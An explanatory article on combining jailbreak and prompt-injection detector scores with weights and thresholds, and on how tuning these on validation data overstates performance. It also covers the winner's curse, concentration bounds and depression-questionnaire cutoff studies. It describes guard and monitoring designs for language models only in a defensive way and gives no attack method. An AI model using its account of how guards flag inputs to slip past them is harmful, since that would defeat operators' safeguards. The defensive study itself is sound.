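# Choosing thresholds and weights for combined detector scores: validation overfitting and honest reporting

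## What is chosen when detector scores are combined?

A detector is a program that reads an input and returns a score, a number that is higher the more the input resembles something the operator wants to stop. Companies that run large language models use detectors as guards against two main kinds of attack. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. Prompt injections are instructions planted in a message, web page or document to override the operator's own. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, describes the common arrangement, in which the guard sits in front of the model, blocks whatever it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest unchanged. The guard can fail by forwarding an attack or by blocking a harmless request.

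Detectors differ in which attacks they catch, so developers often run several and combine their scores into one. Doctors do the same with diagnostic tests, and the arithmetic is the same, with patients who have the disease in place of attacks.

### Weights and a threshold

The simplest merger is a weighted sum. With m detectors, the combined score of an input x is

s(x) = w1·s1(x) + w2·s2(x) + ... + wm·sm(x)

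where s1(x) is the score from detector 1, w1 is the weight on that score, and so on. The guard flags x when s(x) is at least t, the threshold. One particular combination of weights and threshold is a setting. Doubling all the weights and the threshold together changes no decision, so developers usually make the weights add up to 1. With two detectors, A and B, that leaves a single weight to choose: w for A and 1 − w for B.

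Suppose detector A scores a prompt 0.80 and detector B scores it 0.30. If the weight on A is w = 0.5, the combined score is 0.55, and a threshold of 0.50 flags the prompt. With w = 0.2, the combined score drops to 0.40 and the prompt passes the same threshold, though neither detector has changed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such a sum in the guard it built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, scores every exchange. When that score passes a first threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built from a smaller language model also scores the exchange. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Both outputs are logits, raw numbers that can take any value, so the threshold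 on the sum need not lie between 0 and 1.

Training sets each detector's parameters, and the threshold is normally chosen afterwards. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training minimised cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. This penalty doesn't include a threshold, and they chose one only after training.

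The weights for combining detectors can be learned in training or chosen afterward. When Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers, they left the trained classifiers unchanged and chose, for each pair, the weight that gave the lowest attack success rate on their test set of jailbreak attempts. In *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography*, Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues (2026) instead trained further models to combine the outputs of five video networks for detecting a heart-valve defect in ultrasound clips. This method, known as stacking, left only the threshold to choose.

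Some detectors also use reference data, scoring an input by comparing it with a stored bank of harmless and malicious examples. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, separates this bank from the harmless examples used to set the threshold t. Replacing the threshold examples changes only t, while replacing the reference bank can change both the scores and t.

### Counting hits and errors

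Take two detectors and a validation split, which is labelled data for choosing the setting, of 1,000 harmless inputs and 200 attacks. The counts below are hypothetical. With w = 0.5 and t = 0.50 the guard does this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 170 true positives (TP) | 30 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| Harmless inputs | 40 false positives (FP) | 960 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |

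All the usual measures that depend on a threshold come out of these four cells.

- Recall is the share of attacks that the guard flags: TP/(TP + FN) = 170/200 = 0.85. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the guard flags: FP/(FP + TN) = 40/1,000 = 0.04. Medicine reports one minus this number, the specificity.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks: TP/(TP + FP) = 170/210 = 0.81.
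- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 340/410 = 0.83.

A setting's operating point is its recall and FPR, each of which uses only one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks (200 in 1,200 here). F1 also uses both rows, but not the true negatives.

Attack success rate (ASR) needs more care because papers define it differently. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful as soon as it evades the detector, so ASR is one minus recall, or FN/(TP + FN) = 30/200 = 15%. But a model may refuse a harmful request that the guard let through. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on its detector, ReFuse, as successful only if it gets past the detector and the model then complies. If the model refuses 18 of the 30 missed attacks,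 the same guard has a "defended ASR" of 12/200, or 6%.

### Moving the threshold

Now hold w at 0.5 and slide t.

| t | Attacks flagged (of 200) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 184 | 90 | 0.920 | 0.090 | 0.672 | 0.776 |
| 0.50 | 170 | 40 | 0.850 | 0.040 | 0.810 | 0.829 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.938 | 0.833 |
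| 0.70 | 120 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.002 | 0.984 | 0.745 |

Raising t can only remove flags, so recall and FPR never rise and defended ASR never falls. The evasion version of ASR rises by exactly as much as recall falls, from 8% at the top of the table to 40% at the bottom. Precision usually rises, but it drops if the newly unflagged inputs are all attacks. F1 rises and then falls.

Changing the threshold alone can change F1 a lot. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an ensemble of small neural networks for detecting injections and jailbreaks. The same networks had a validation F1 of 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65.

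Changing the threshold does not change AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless input, and one can compute it by comparing each attack with each harmless input. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless inputs score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the attacks with no false alarms, and a threshold of 0.35 catches all three with one false alarm, but AUC is the same for both because the pairs are the same. Changing the weights can change AUC because it can reorder the inputs.

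This makes AUC useful for comparing detectors whose thresholds came from different sources, and Shire and Kim use it that way. But AUC describes the whole ranking, while a guard runs at a single threshold. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the models that ranked inputs best overall were not always the best at the low FPRs a cautious operator would want.

### The grid search

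To choose w and t together, developers commonly try every combination on a grid. Let w run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11 values, and t from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101. The grid then holds 11 × 101 = 1,111 settings. The search goes like this:

1. Run A and B once on all 1,200 validation inputs and store the 2,400 scores. The search does not need the detectors again.
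2. For each of the 11 weights, compute the 1,200 combined scores.
3. For each of the 101 thresholds, fill in the four cells and compute the objective, the single number that the search tries to make as good as possible. F1 is a common choice.
4. Keep the setting with the best value, and break ties by a rule fixed beforehand.
5. Freeze that setting and apply it unchanged to other data.

Choosing the weight w and the threshold t takes little compute because it involves no retraining. At w = 1 the guard is detector A alone, and at w = 0 it is detector B alone. At t = 0.00 the guard flags everything (if scores cannot go below zero), which gives a recall of 1, an FPR of 1 and an F1 of 400/1,400, or 0.29.

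Ties between thresholds are common. If no validation input has a combined score from 0.55 up to but not including 0.56, thresholds of 0.55 and 0.56 flag the same inputs and get the same F1, but only the 0.55 threshold would flag a later input that scores 0.555. Nikolaidis and colleagues searched 1,001 thresholds from 0.000 to 1.000 for the best F1 and took the smallest of any tied values, because they had screening in mind and a lower threshold tends to favour recall. Shire and Kim also maximised F1, in steps of 0.002.

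A finer threshold grid eventually stops producing new sets of flagged inputs. For a fixed w, 1,200 inputs have at most 1,200 distinct combined scores, so varying the threshold can produce at most 1,201 different sets. Some developers therefore take their candidate thresholds from the scores themselves.

### Four kinds of data

The developer fits the detectors on the training data, along with the weights if they are learned in training. The developer then chooses the setting on the validation split, which some papers call the development or calibration split. The test split comes from the same source as the validation split and is used only after the setting is fixed. It is needed because the chosen setting's validation result tends to exceed its true performance, a gap known as selection optimism. An external set comes from a different source and is not used in training or in choosing the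 setting.

The main corpus of PIDS-Bench is split into 27,093 training, 3,989 validation and 3,918 test prompts. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase of a source example into the same split as the original, which keeps near-copies of training prompts out of the test split. Three further sets come from independent sources: 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, 2,000 prompts from other domains and 1,998 in other formats. Shire and Kim used the validation split only to set thresholds for the detectors they trained themselves, and left the off-the-shelf detectors at their native cut-offs.

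The boundaries between validation, test and external data are not always this clear. Kramár and colleagues deliberately drew their test data from different distributions than their validation data. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts are all about coding in the test split but never in the validation split. Their test split therefore partly serves as an external set. Nikolaidis and colleagues had only 90 patients, too few to set a separate group aside permanently, so they rotated the test group. They used 60 patients for training and choosing the threshold and the other 30 for testing, and repeated this until every patient had been in the test group once.

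### Which setting wins

The grid search returns whatever the objective rewards. Here are winners from the 1,111 settings under four objectives, on the same stored scores:

| Objective | Winning w | Winning t | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.830 | 0.024 | 0.874 | 0.851 |
| Highest recall with FPR at most 1% | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.765 | 0.009 | 0.944 | 0.845 |
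| Lowest cost, one missed attack costs as much as 5 false alarms | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.930 | 0.084 | 0.689 | 0.791 |
| Lowest cost, one false alarm costs as much as 10 missed attacks | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.630 | 0.002 | 0.984 | 0.768 |

The weights, like the thresholds, depend on the limit on false alarms. One detector may be better at separating the most blatant attacks from everything else, while the other is better at ambiguous cases. A strict limit gives more weight to the first detector.

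Published detectors use most of these objectives and a few others. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* maximises macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless inputs, and also reports recall at preset FPRs. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and injections in text and images, considers only thresholds with a validation FPR below 0.001 and picks the one that misses the fewest attacks. This limit is strict, since a single false alarm in 1,000 harmless inputs gives an FPR of exactly 0.001 and rules the threshold out.

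A cap on false alarms can also set the threshold when the data contains no attacks. *Beyond AUROC* places t at the 95th or 99th percentile of the scores of harmless inputs, for an FPR budget of 5% or 1%. For their research comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each system's threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which monitors streams of prompts for new kinds of jailbreak, uses two caps. It takes the smallest threshold that keeps two alarm rates within preset limits, one for streams from a single familiar source and one for streams that switch between familiar sources.

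Other fields often start from the ROC curve, which plots recall against FPR for every threshold. *The best of all worlds* (2026), on detecting gravitational waves, averages the scores of five models and takes the threshold whose point on the curve is closest to the top-left corner, where recall is 1 and FPR is 0. It then lowers this threshold until recall passes a target to get a lenient one, and raises it until FPR drops below a chosen value to get a strict one. Of the four settings in the table above, the one with w = 0.6 is closest to the corner and also has the largest difference J = recall − FPR, so either rule would pick it.

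The weights in a cost objective can apply to error rates or to individual errors, and this can change which setting is chosen. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions that look like attacks. Their validation data include none of those security questions, so the threshold depends only on the ten-to-one ratio between the first two weights. The last row of the table has the same ratio, but it applies to individual errors. With five times as many harmless inputs as attacks, ten to one on rates is equivalent to two to one on individual errors, so minimising their objective over the same four settings gives w = 0.3 and t = 0.62.

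## Why does the best validation score overstate performance?

The grid search over 1,111 settings selected one with a validation F1 of 0.851. That setting would probably score lower on new inputs from the same source, even though the 0.851 was computed correctly. The score is based on 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, and another sample of the same size would typically move it by about 0.02 in either direction. The search kept the highest of 1,111 such scores, and the highest score usually reflects both a good setting and a sample that happened to favor it.

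### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions. Several oil companies estimate how much oil lies under a tract of land, and the company with the highest estimate bids the most and wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, so the winner overpays. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by their estimated value.

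Suppose setting i has a true recall μi and a validation recall Vi that is right on average, so E[Vi] = μi.

1. The highest validation recall is at least as high as the validation recall of the truly best setting. On average, then, it is at least as high as the best true recall.
2. The true recall of the winning setting cannot exceed the best true recall.
3. So the winner's validation recall is, on average, at least as high as its true recall. It is strictly higher unless the same setting wins on every draw.

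For the size of the bias, take settings that all have the same FPR and a true recall of 0.90. Measured on 200 attacks, each recall has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent from setting to setting, the best one looks too good by this much:

| Independent settings | Expected excess, in standard errors | With 200 attacks | With 2,000 attacks |
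|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |

A developer who tries 100 such settings should expect the winner to show a recall of about 0.953, when every one of them has a recall of 0.90. Going from 10 settings to 1,000 only about doubles the excess, while having ten times as many attacks cuts it by two thirds. (The table treats the errors as normally distributed. Exact counts give slightly less, 3.1 and 4.9 points for 10 and 100 settings with 200 attacks, because a recall of 0.90 has less room to err upward than downward.)

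The excess shrinks when some settings really are better than others, because luck then decides the winner less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart, correcting an error in their original simulation that had made the effect look too small. When the distance is zero, the winner's estimated value exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. The excess falls to 0.54 at a distance of one standard error (the original paper had 0.22) and to 0.21 at two. The truly best option wins 73% of the time at one standard error and 92% at two. Neighbouring settings on a fine grid usually differ by much less than one standard error, so a grid search is closer to the zero-distance case.

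Machine learning researchers often trace the argument to Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance*. They trained a classifier with two tunable parameters on 256 artificial examples, for which they could compute the true error. They then measured its error across a fine grid of parameter values on each of 100 validation sets of 64 examples. Averaged over the sets, the measured error was very close to the true error at every grid point, so each estimate was approximately unbiased. But the parameter values with the lowest measured error varied from set to set, and on any single set that lowest error was well below the true error of the chosen classifier. With validation sets of 256 examples, the choices varied less and their true errors were closer to the best available.

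A Bayesian correction can adjust the winner's score without new data. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on Smith and Winkler's work, describes their method, which is to state beforehand how much the true values are likely to vary, then pull each estimate toward the average accordingly. Suppose true recalls vary around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the winner shows 0.94 on 200 attacks, where the standard error is about 2.1 points. The corrected estimate keeps 1²/(1² + 2.1²), or about 18%, of the 4-point lead, which gives a recall of 0.907. Assuming a standard deviation of 3 points instead would give 0.927, so the result depends on an assumption that a fresh test split doesn't require.

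### Why 1,111 settings are not 1,111 independent tries

All 1,111 settings are measured on the same attacks, and neighbouring settings flag nearly the same ones, so their errors are far from independent. If the errors were independent, the best setting would look about 7 points too good on 200 attacks, so the actual overstatement should be smaller.

Suppose two settings both have a true recall of 0.90 and disagree on only 2% of attacks. In a validation set of 200 attacks, they differ on about four, and only those four can make their recalls differ. The standard error of the difference is √(0.02/200), or 1.0 point, compared with 3.0 points for two independent settings. The correlation between their errors is 0.89. If every pair among 100 such settings has this correlation, the best validation recall is expected to exceed the true recall by √(1 − 0.89) times the excess for independent settings.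 This is 1.8 points instead of 5.3, about the same as for the best of three independent settings.

When the settings' errors are correlated, searching for the best setting adds less bias, but the validation figure is no more precise. If the 200 attacks happen to be easy, all 100 settings look good, and the best one's measured recall can still be several points too high. But the attacks are just as likely to be hard, so this shared error averages to zero over many draws of attacks. The search adds bias only through the part of the error that differs between settings.

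The size of the grid therefore overstates the number of independent tries, but developers can also leave tries out of their record of the search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people often experiment informally with data preparation without realising that this is also tuning. With detectors, this could mean trying several ways to truncate long prompts or to rescale two scores before adding them. If the developer compares these options on the validation split and keeps the best, the search was larger than the 1,111 settings in the write-up, and the extra options' results may be less correlated than those of neighbouring thresholds.

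### One fixed score and any number of thresholds

If the developer fixes the weights before looking at the validation split and chooses only the threshold, the error in the validation recall has a limit that doesn't depend on how many thresholds the developer tries.

Plotting recall for every threshold t draws the distribution of attack scores, turned upside down. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1956 how far a distribution measured on a sample can stray from the true one, and Pascal Massart found the best constant for their inequality in 1990. With n independent attacks, the following holds with probability at least 1 − d:

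|validation recall at t − true recall at t| ≤ √(ln(2/d)/(2n)) for every t at once

At 95% confidence (d = 0.05), the right-hand side is 9.6 points for 200 attacks and 3.0 points for 2,000. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, so it holds for whichever one the search picks, whether the grid has 101 thresholds or a million.

For a single threshold fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 9.6 points. Covering 101 thresholds by adding up their chances of failure widens the margin to 14.4 points, and covering 10,001 widens it to 18.0. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality keeps the margin at 9.6 points for all thresholds on one score because they are nested, meaning that any threshold that flags one attack also flags every attack that scores higher. A search over these thresholds therefore has very little freedom to fit the peculiarities of the sample.

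The 9.6 points are a worst case. For a threshold chosen in advance with a true recall of 0.90, the usual 95% margin on 200 attacks is 4.2 points. The average bias from choosing a threshold is also smaller than the bound. The chosen threshold's overestimate can't exceed the largest overestimate on the recall curve, which in large samples averages about √(π/(8n)), or 4.4 points for 200 attacks and 1.4 for 2,000.

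The same inequality applies to the FPR, with n as the number of harmless inputs. Setting d to 0.025 for each rate covers both at once with 95% confidence and gives margins of 10.5 points for 200 attacks and 4.7 points for 1,000 harmless inputs. The earlier setting with w = 0.5 and t = 0.60 had a validation recall of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.010, so its true recall is between 0.645 and 0.855 and its true FPR is at most 0.057. The recall range is useful, but the FPR bound is too loose to show that the FPR is below a 1% limit.

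All of this assumes that the attacks are independent draws from the population of interest. If the 200 attacks are five paraphrases of each of 40 originals, and paraphrases of the same original always score alike, n is 40 and the bound is 21 points. Shire and Kim kept paraphrases of the same original in the same split, but that doesn't make them independent.

### What tuned weights add

Each choice of weights produces a new combined score with its own recall curve. The inequality applies to each curve separately, so a search over weights needs a wider margin. With a finite grid of K weight combinations, dividing d by K is enough, and the bound becomes √(ln(2K/d)/(2n)). Here are the values at 95% confidence for weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1:

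| Detectors | Weight combinations (K) | Bound with 200 attacks | Bound with 2,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 11 | 12.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 66 | 14.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 1,001 | 16.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 92,378 | 19.4 points | 6.1 points |

These are again worst cases, and they ignore the correlation between neighbouring weights. Still, 2,000 attacks keep the error moderate with ten detectors, while 200 give only a weak guarantee even with two.

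If the weights can take any value, the number of combinations, K, is infinite and counting them no longer works. Statistical learning theory instead uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of rules can divide into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. A threshold on one fixed score has a VC dimension of 1, because it can flag or pass a single input but can never flag only the lower-scoring of two.

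With m detectors, each input is a point in m-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each score. A weighted sum with a threshold flags every point on one side of a flat boundary. These flagged regions are half-spaces, which have a VC dimension of m + 1. For two detectors, a straight line can divide three points that don't lie on one line in all eight possible ways, but no four points can be divided in all sixteen. If the developer rules out negative weights, the dimension drops to m. In standard theory, the largest gap between validation and true error rates shrinks roughly like √((m + 1)/n), where n is the number of labelled validation examples. By that measure, ten detectors need nearly four times as many examples as two for the same guarantee.

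The number of different outcomes available to the search grows quickly as detectors are added. On 1,200 inputs, one fixed score allows 1,201 different sets of flagged inputs. By a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, two detectors with any weights allow up to 1,438,802 sets, and five allow up to about 41 trillion. The theorem also implies that if ten detectors output pure noise and 22 inputs are labelled attack or harmless by coin flips, there is a 50% chance that some choice of weights and threshold separates the two groups perfectly, giving a validation recall of 1 and an FPR of 0.

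Cawley and Talbot found the same tendency on real data when they compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simpler version has one scale parameter for all the input features, and the flexible version has a separate one for each feature. Since the simpler version is a special case of the flexible one, the best possible flexible classifier is at least as good. Yet on eight of the 13 datasets, the flexible version had lower validation error but higher test error. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, the test error was 22.8% for the flexible version and 16.7% for the simpler one.

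However, the flexible version cut the test error from 3.0% to 2.2% on an image dataset with 1,300 training examples. Changing a scale parameter in the experiment also changed the whole trained classifier, which gave the search more freedom than reweighting a few stored scores would. The experiment is therefore evidence for the direction of the effect for detector weights, but only weak evidence for its size.

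### Choosing a threshold for F1 when attacks are rare

In the examples so far, every setting had about the same amount of noise. F1 can be much noisier at some thresholds than at others, because a high threshold flags few inputs and one lucky hit among them can change the result. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked through an extreme case where the classifier is uninformative. Its score for each example is the base rate b plus random noise unrelated to the label.

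If a classifier's scores are unrelated to the labels and a share b of inputs is positive, flagging a share q of all inputs gives a recall of q and a precision of b. F1 is then 2bq/(b + q), which rises with q, so the best threshold flags every input and gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b).

A developer who picks the threshold from n labelled inputs may see something else. Consider the threshold that flags only the highest-scoring input. With probability b, that input is an attack. There is then one true positive, no false positive and bn − 1 false negatives, so

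F1 = 2/(2 + bn − 1) = 2/(1 + bn)

If the top-scoring input happens to be positive, flagging only that input gives a higher F1 than flagging everything when 2/(1 + bn) > 2b/(1 + b), where b is the base rate and n is the number of inputs. This simplifies to n < 1/b², which holds for any sample of fewer than 10,000 inputs at a base rate of 1%, or fewer than a million at 0.1%.

The paper has some arithmetic slips here. Lipton and colleagues give the F1 of the lucky threshold as 2/(2 + bn), which leads to n < (1 − b)/b², almost the same condition when b is small. But their formula for the base rate above which flagging everything gives the higher F1 comes to about 2 in a million for a million examples. The correct value is about 1 in 1,000, which agrees with their condition on n.

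The top input has only a probability b of being an attack, but the search is more likely to choose a bad threshold than this suggests because it also tries every other threshold. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the sample has a million inputs, 100 of them attacks. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.00020. Any threshold that flags at most 9,900 inputs, including at least one attack, does better, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 attacks lands in the top 9,900. The search can easily end up with a threshold that flags under 1% of inputs and has a true recall under 1%, when the correct choice is to flag everything, which has a recall of 1.

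To see how often this happens, Lipton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of several base rates. Each run had a million examples, with random labels at the base rate and scores with a noise variance of 1. In each run they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on those examples and recorded the share of examples it flagged. As the base rate fell, the choice moved from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing. (They describe the correct choice as a threshold of 0. With this much noise, a threshold of 0 would flag only about half of the examples, and flagging everything takes a threshold below the lowest score.)

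Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, is much less prone to this. Every input counts toward accuracy at every threshold, whereas F1 at a high threshold can depend on a handful of flagged inputs. With accuracy, the chance of picking the wrong threshold from a fixed list therefore falls exponentially as n grows, and the most likely mistakes are thresholds close to the best one.

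A validation split with 200 attacks among 1,200 inputs is safe from this particular failure, because 1/b² is only 36. A split that imitates real traffic, with attacks making up 1% or less, could be exposed to it. An informative detector ranks many attacks near the top, so the choice of threshold depends on more than a single lucky hit. Lipton and colleagues say their point holds more generally, but they demonstrate it only for uninformative detectors.

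Even the threshold that truly maximises the chosen metric can be undesirable. In one study, researchers assigned 26,853 subject terms to medical articles and set the thresholds to maximise F1 averaged over terms. The classifier assigned the term "Platypus" to more than a third of the test documents. It could barely recognise articles about platypuses, so the best threshold for F1 flagged far too many. More validation data would fix the noise in choosing a threshold, but only a different objective would fix this over-flagging.

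### Selection optimism and overtuning

A search can produce an inflated validation score without picking a bad setting. If 100 settings have the same true recall, the one with the highest validation recall is as good as any other, and only the reported number is wrong. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines separate quantities for the inflated score and the bad choice.

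Their definitions follow a search one try at a time. After t tries, the current favourite λ*t is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Write val(λ) for a setting's validation error and test(λ) for its true error. Then

selection optimism = test(λ*t) − val(λ*t)

overtuning = test(λ*t) − min over t′ ≤ t of test(λ*t′)

Schneider and colleagues call the first quantity meta-overfitting, which compares two figures for the same setting. Overtuning is the true error of the current favourite minus the lowest true error of any favourite so far, so it is positive only if the search has replaced a better setting with a worse one. For measures where higher is better, such as recall and F1, the signs are reversed.

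They also define test regret, which compares the favourite with every setting tried, including those that were never the favourite. The first two rows below are their numerical example, and the last two are hypothetical additions.

| Try | Validation error | True error | Favourite after this try | Selection optimism | Overtuning | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
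| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

After two tries, the selected setting's validation error is 0.15 below its true error, but the search has still picked the better of the two settings, so there is optimism without overtuning. The third setting has the lowest true error of the four, but the search never selects it, so it counts toward regret and not toward overtuning. The fourth setting causes overtuning because it has a lower validation error than the setting it replaces but a higher true error.

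Overtuning can't occur if every favourite's validation error equals its true error, or if validation errors are too low by the same amount at every setting, because the favourites are still ranked correctly. For example, if a detector's validation recall were 5 points too high at every setting, the setting with the highest validation recall would still have the highest true recall.

Overtuning depends on the order in which the search tries the settings. If the fourth setting in the table had come first, no later setting would have replaced it, and overtuning would be zero even though the search ended with the same choice. The order matters in step-by-step searches, where the developer could have stopped earlier. A grid search over stored scores evaluates every setting in an arbitrary order, so test regret describes its mistakes better.

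Cawley and Talbot showed in 2010 that tuning a classifier step by step can overfit the validation data. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and, on each one, adjusted a classifier's parameters for 100 steps to lower the cross-validation error. (Cross-validation divides the data into parts, here four, and uses each in turn as the validation split.) On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the 64 examples. For honest reporting, they recommend nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search inside each fold.

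They also concluded that low variance can matter more than low bias in a measure used to choose a setting. Bias is the systematic part of an estimate's error, and variance is the part that changes from sample to sample. If a measure is wrong by a similar amount for every setting, the best setting still scores highest, whereas an unbiased measure with high variance may rank another setting first. But a biased measure is misleading when used to report a setting's performance, however stable it is.

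A search can be worth running even if it overtunes somewhat. About 60% of the tuning runs that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed showed no overtuning, and they give a hypothetical case in which it does little harm. One developer tries a single setting, with a validation error of 0.30 and a true error of 0.35. Another tries ten and ends with a setting whose validation error is 0.18 and true error is 0.22. The second developer had earlier favoured a setting with a true error of 0.20, so the search overtuned by 0.02, but the final setting's true error is still 0.13 lower than the first developer's.

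## How large has the overstatement been when measured?

To measure selection optimism, a researcher has to know how a setting truly performs, and a validation split of 1,200 inputs can't show that. Research on depression screening comes closest, because researchers in that field have pooled data on tens of thousands of participants from earlier studies.

### Cut-offs for a depression questionnaire

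The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) asks nine questions about symptoms of depression. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 27, and the usual threshold, or cut-off, is 10. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) pooled 100 studies that had compared the questionnaire with a diagnostic interview. The interviews identified major depression in 4,541 of the 44,503 participants (10%).

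Levis and colleagues treated this pool as the whole population. In it, a cut-off of 8 gave the highest J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people). For each sample, they found the cut-off with the highest J and recorded its sensitivity and specificity in that sample.

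The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the pool's values at a cut-off of 8. The J column is the sum of the two columns before it.

| People per sample | Cases, on average | Sensitivity, chosen cut-off | Specificity, chosen cut-off | J, chosen cut-off | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
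| 500 | 51 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

Samples of every size gave nearly correct sensitivities on average when the cut-off was fixed at 8 beforehand. The overstatement therefore comes from choosing the cut-off on the same sample used to measure sensitivity, not from the sample being small.

These differences compare the chosen cut-off with a cut-off of 8, not with its own true performance, so they don't measure selection optimism exactly. A cut-off of 6 is more sensitive than one of 8, so some of the 6.4 points could be genuine. But no cut-off has a higher true J in the pool than 8, so the average selection optimism in J must be at least 7.0 points with 100 people and 1.2 points with 1,000.

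Sensitivity is overstated more than specificity because cases are rare. A sample of 100 has about 10 cases and 90 people without depression, so one case changes sensitivity by 10 points, while one non-case changes specificity by only 1.1 points. J counts both rates equally. Suppose one case and four non-cases score exactly 7. Lowering the cut-off from 8 to 7 raises sensitivity by 10 points and lowers specificity by 4.4, so J rises by 5.6 points. If instead no case scores 8 or 9, raising the cut-off to 10 leaves sensitivity unchanged and can only improve specificity. The best cut-off therefore depends mostly on what the ten cases happen to score. Measured sensitivity is too high on average, while specificity rises in some samples and falls in others.

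The average error in specificity was small because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In samples with a chosen cut-off of 5 or lower, specificity was 16 to 17 points below the pool's figure, and in samples with a cut-off of 11 or higher, it was 9 to 11 points above. Sensitivity was too high on average even in the samples that led to the correct cut-off of 8.

In samples of 100 people, the cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples gave a cut-off of 8. In samples of 1,000 people, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% gave 8.

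Published studies of the PHQ-9 are closer in size to the small samples. The 100 pooled studies had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases, and their best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% of the studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended the new cut-off for their population. The resampling produced just as wide a spread from a single population, although researchers often take such differences as a sign that different groups need different cut-offs.

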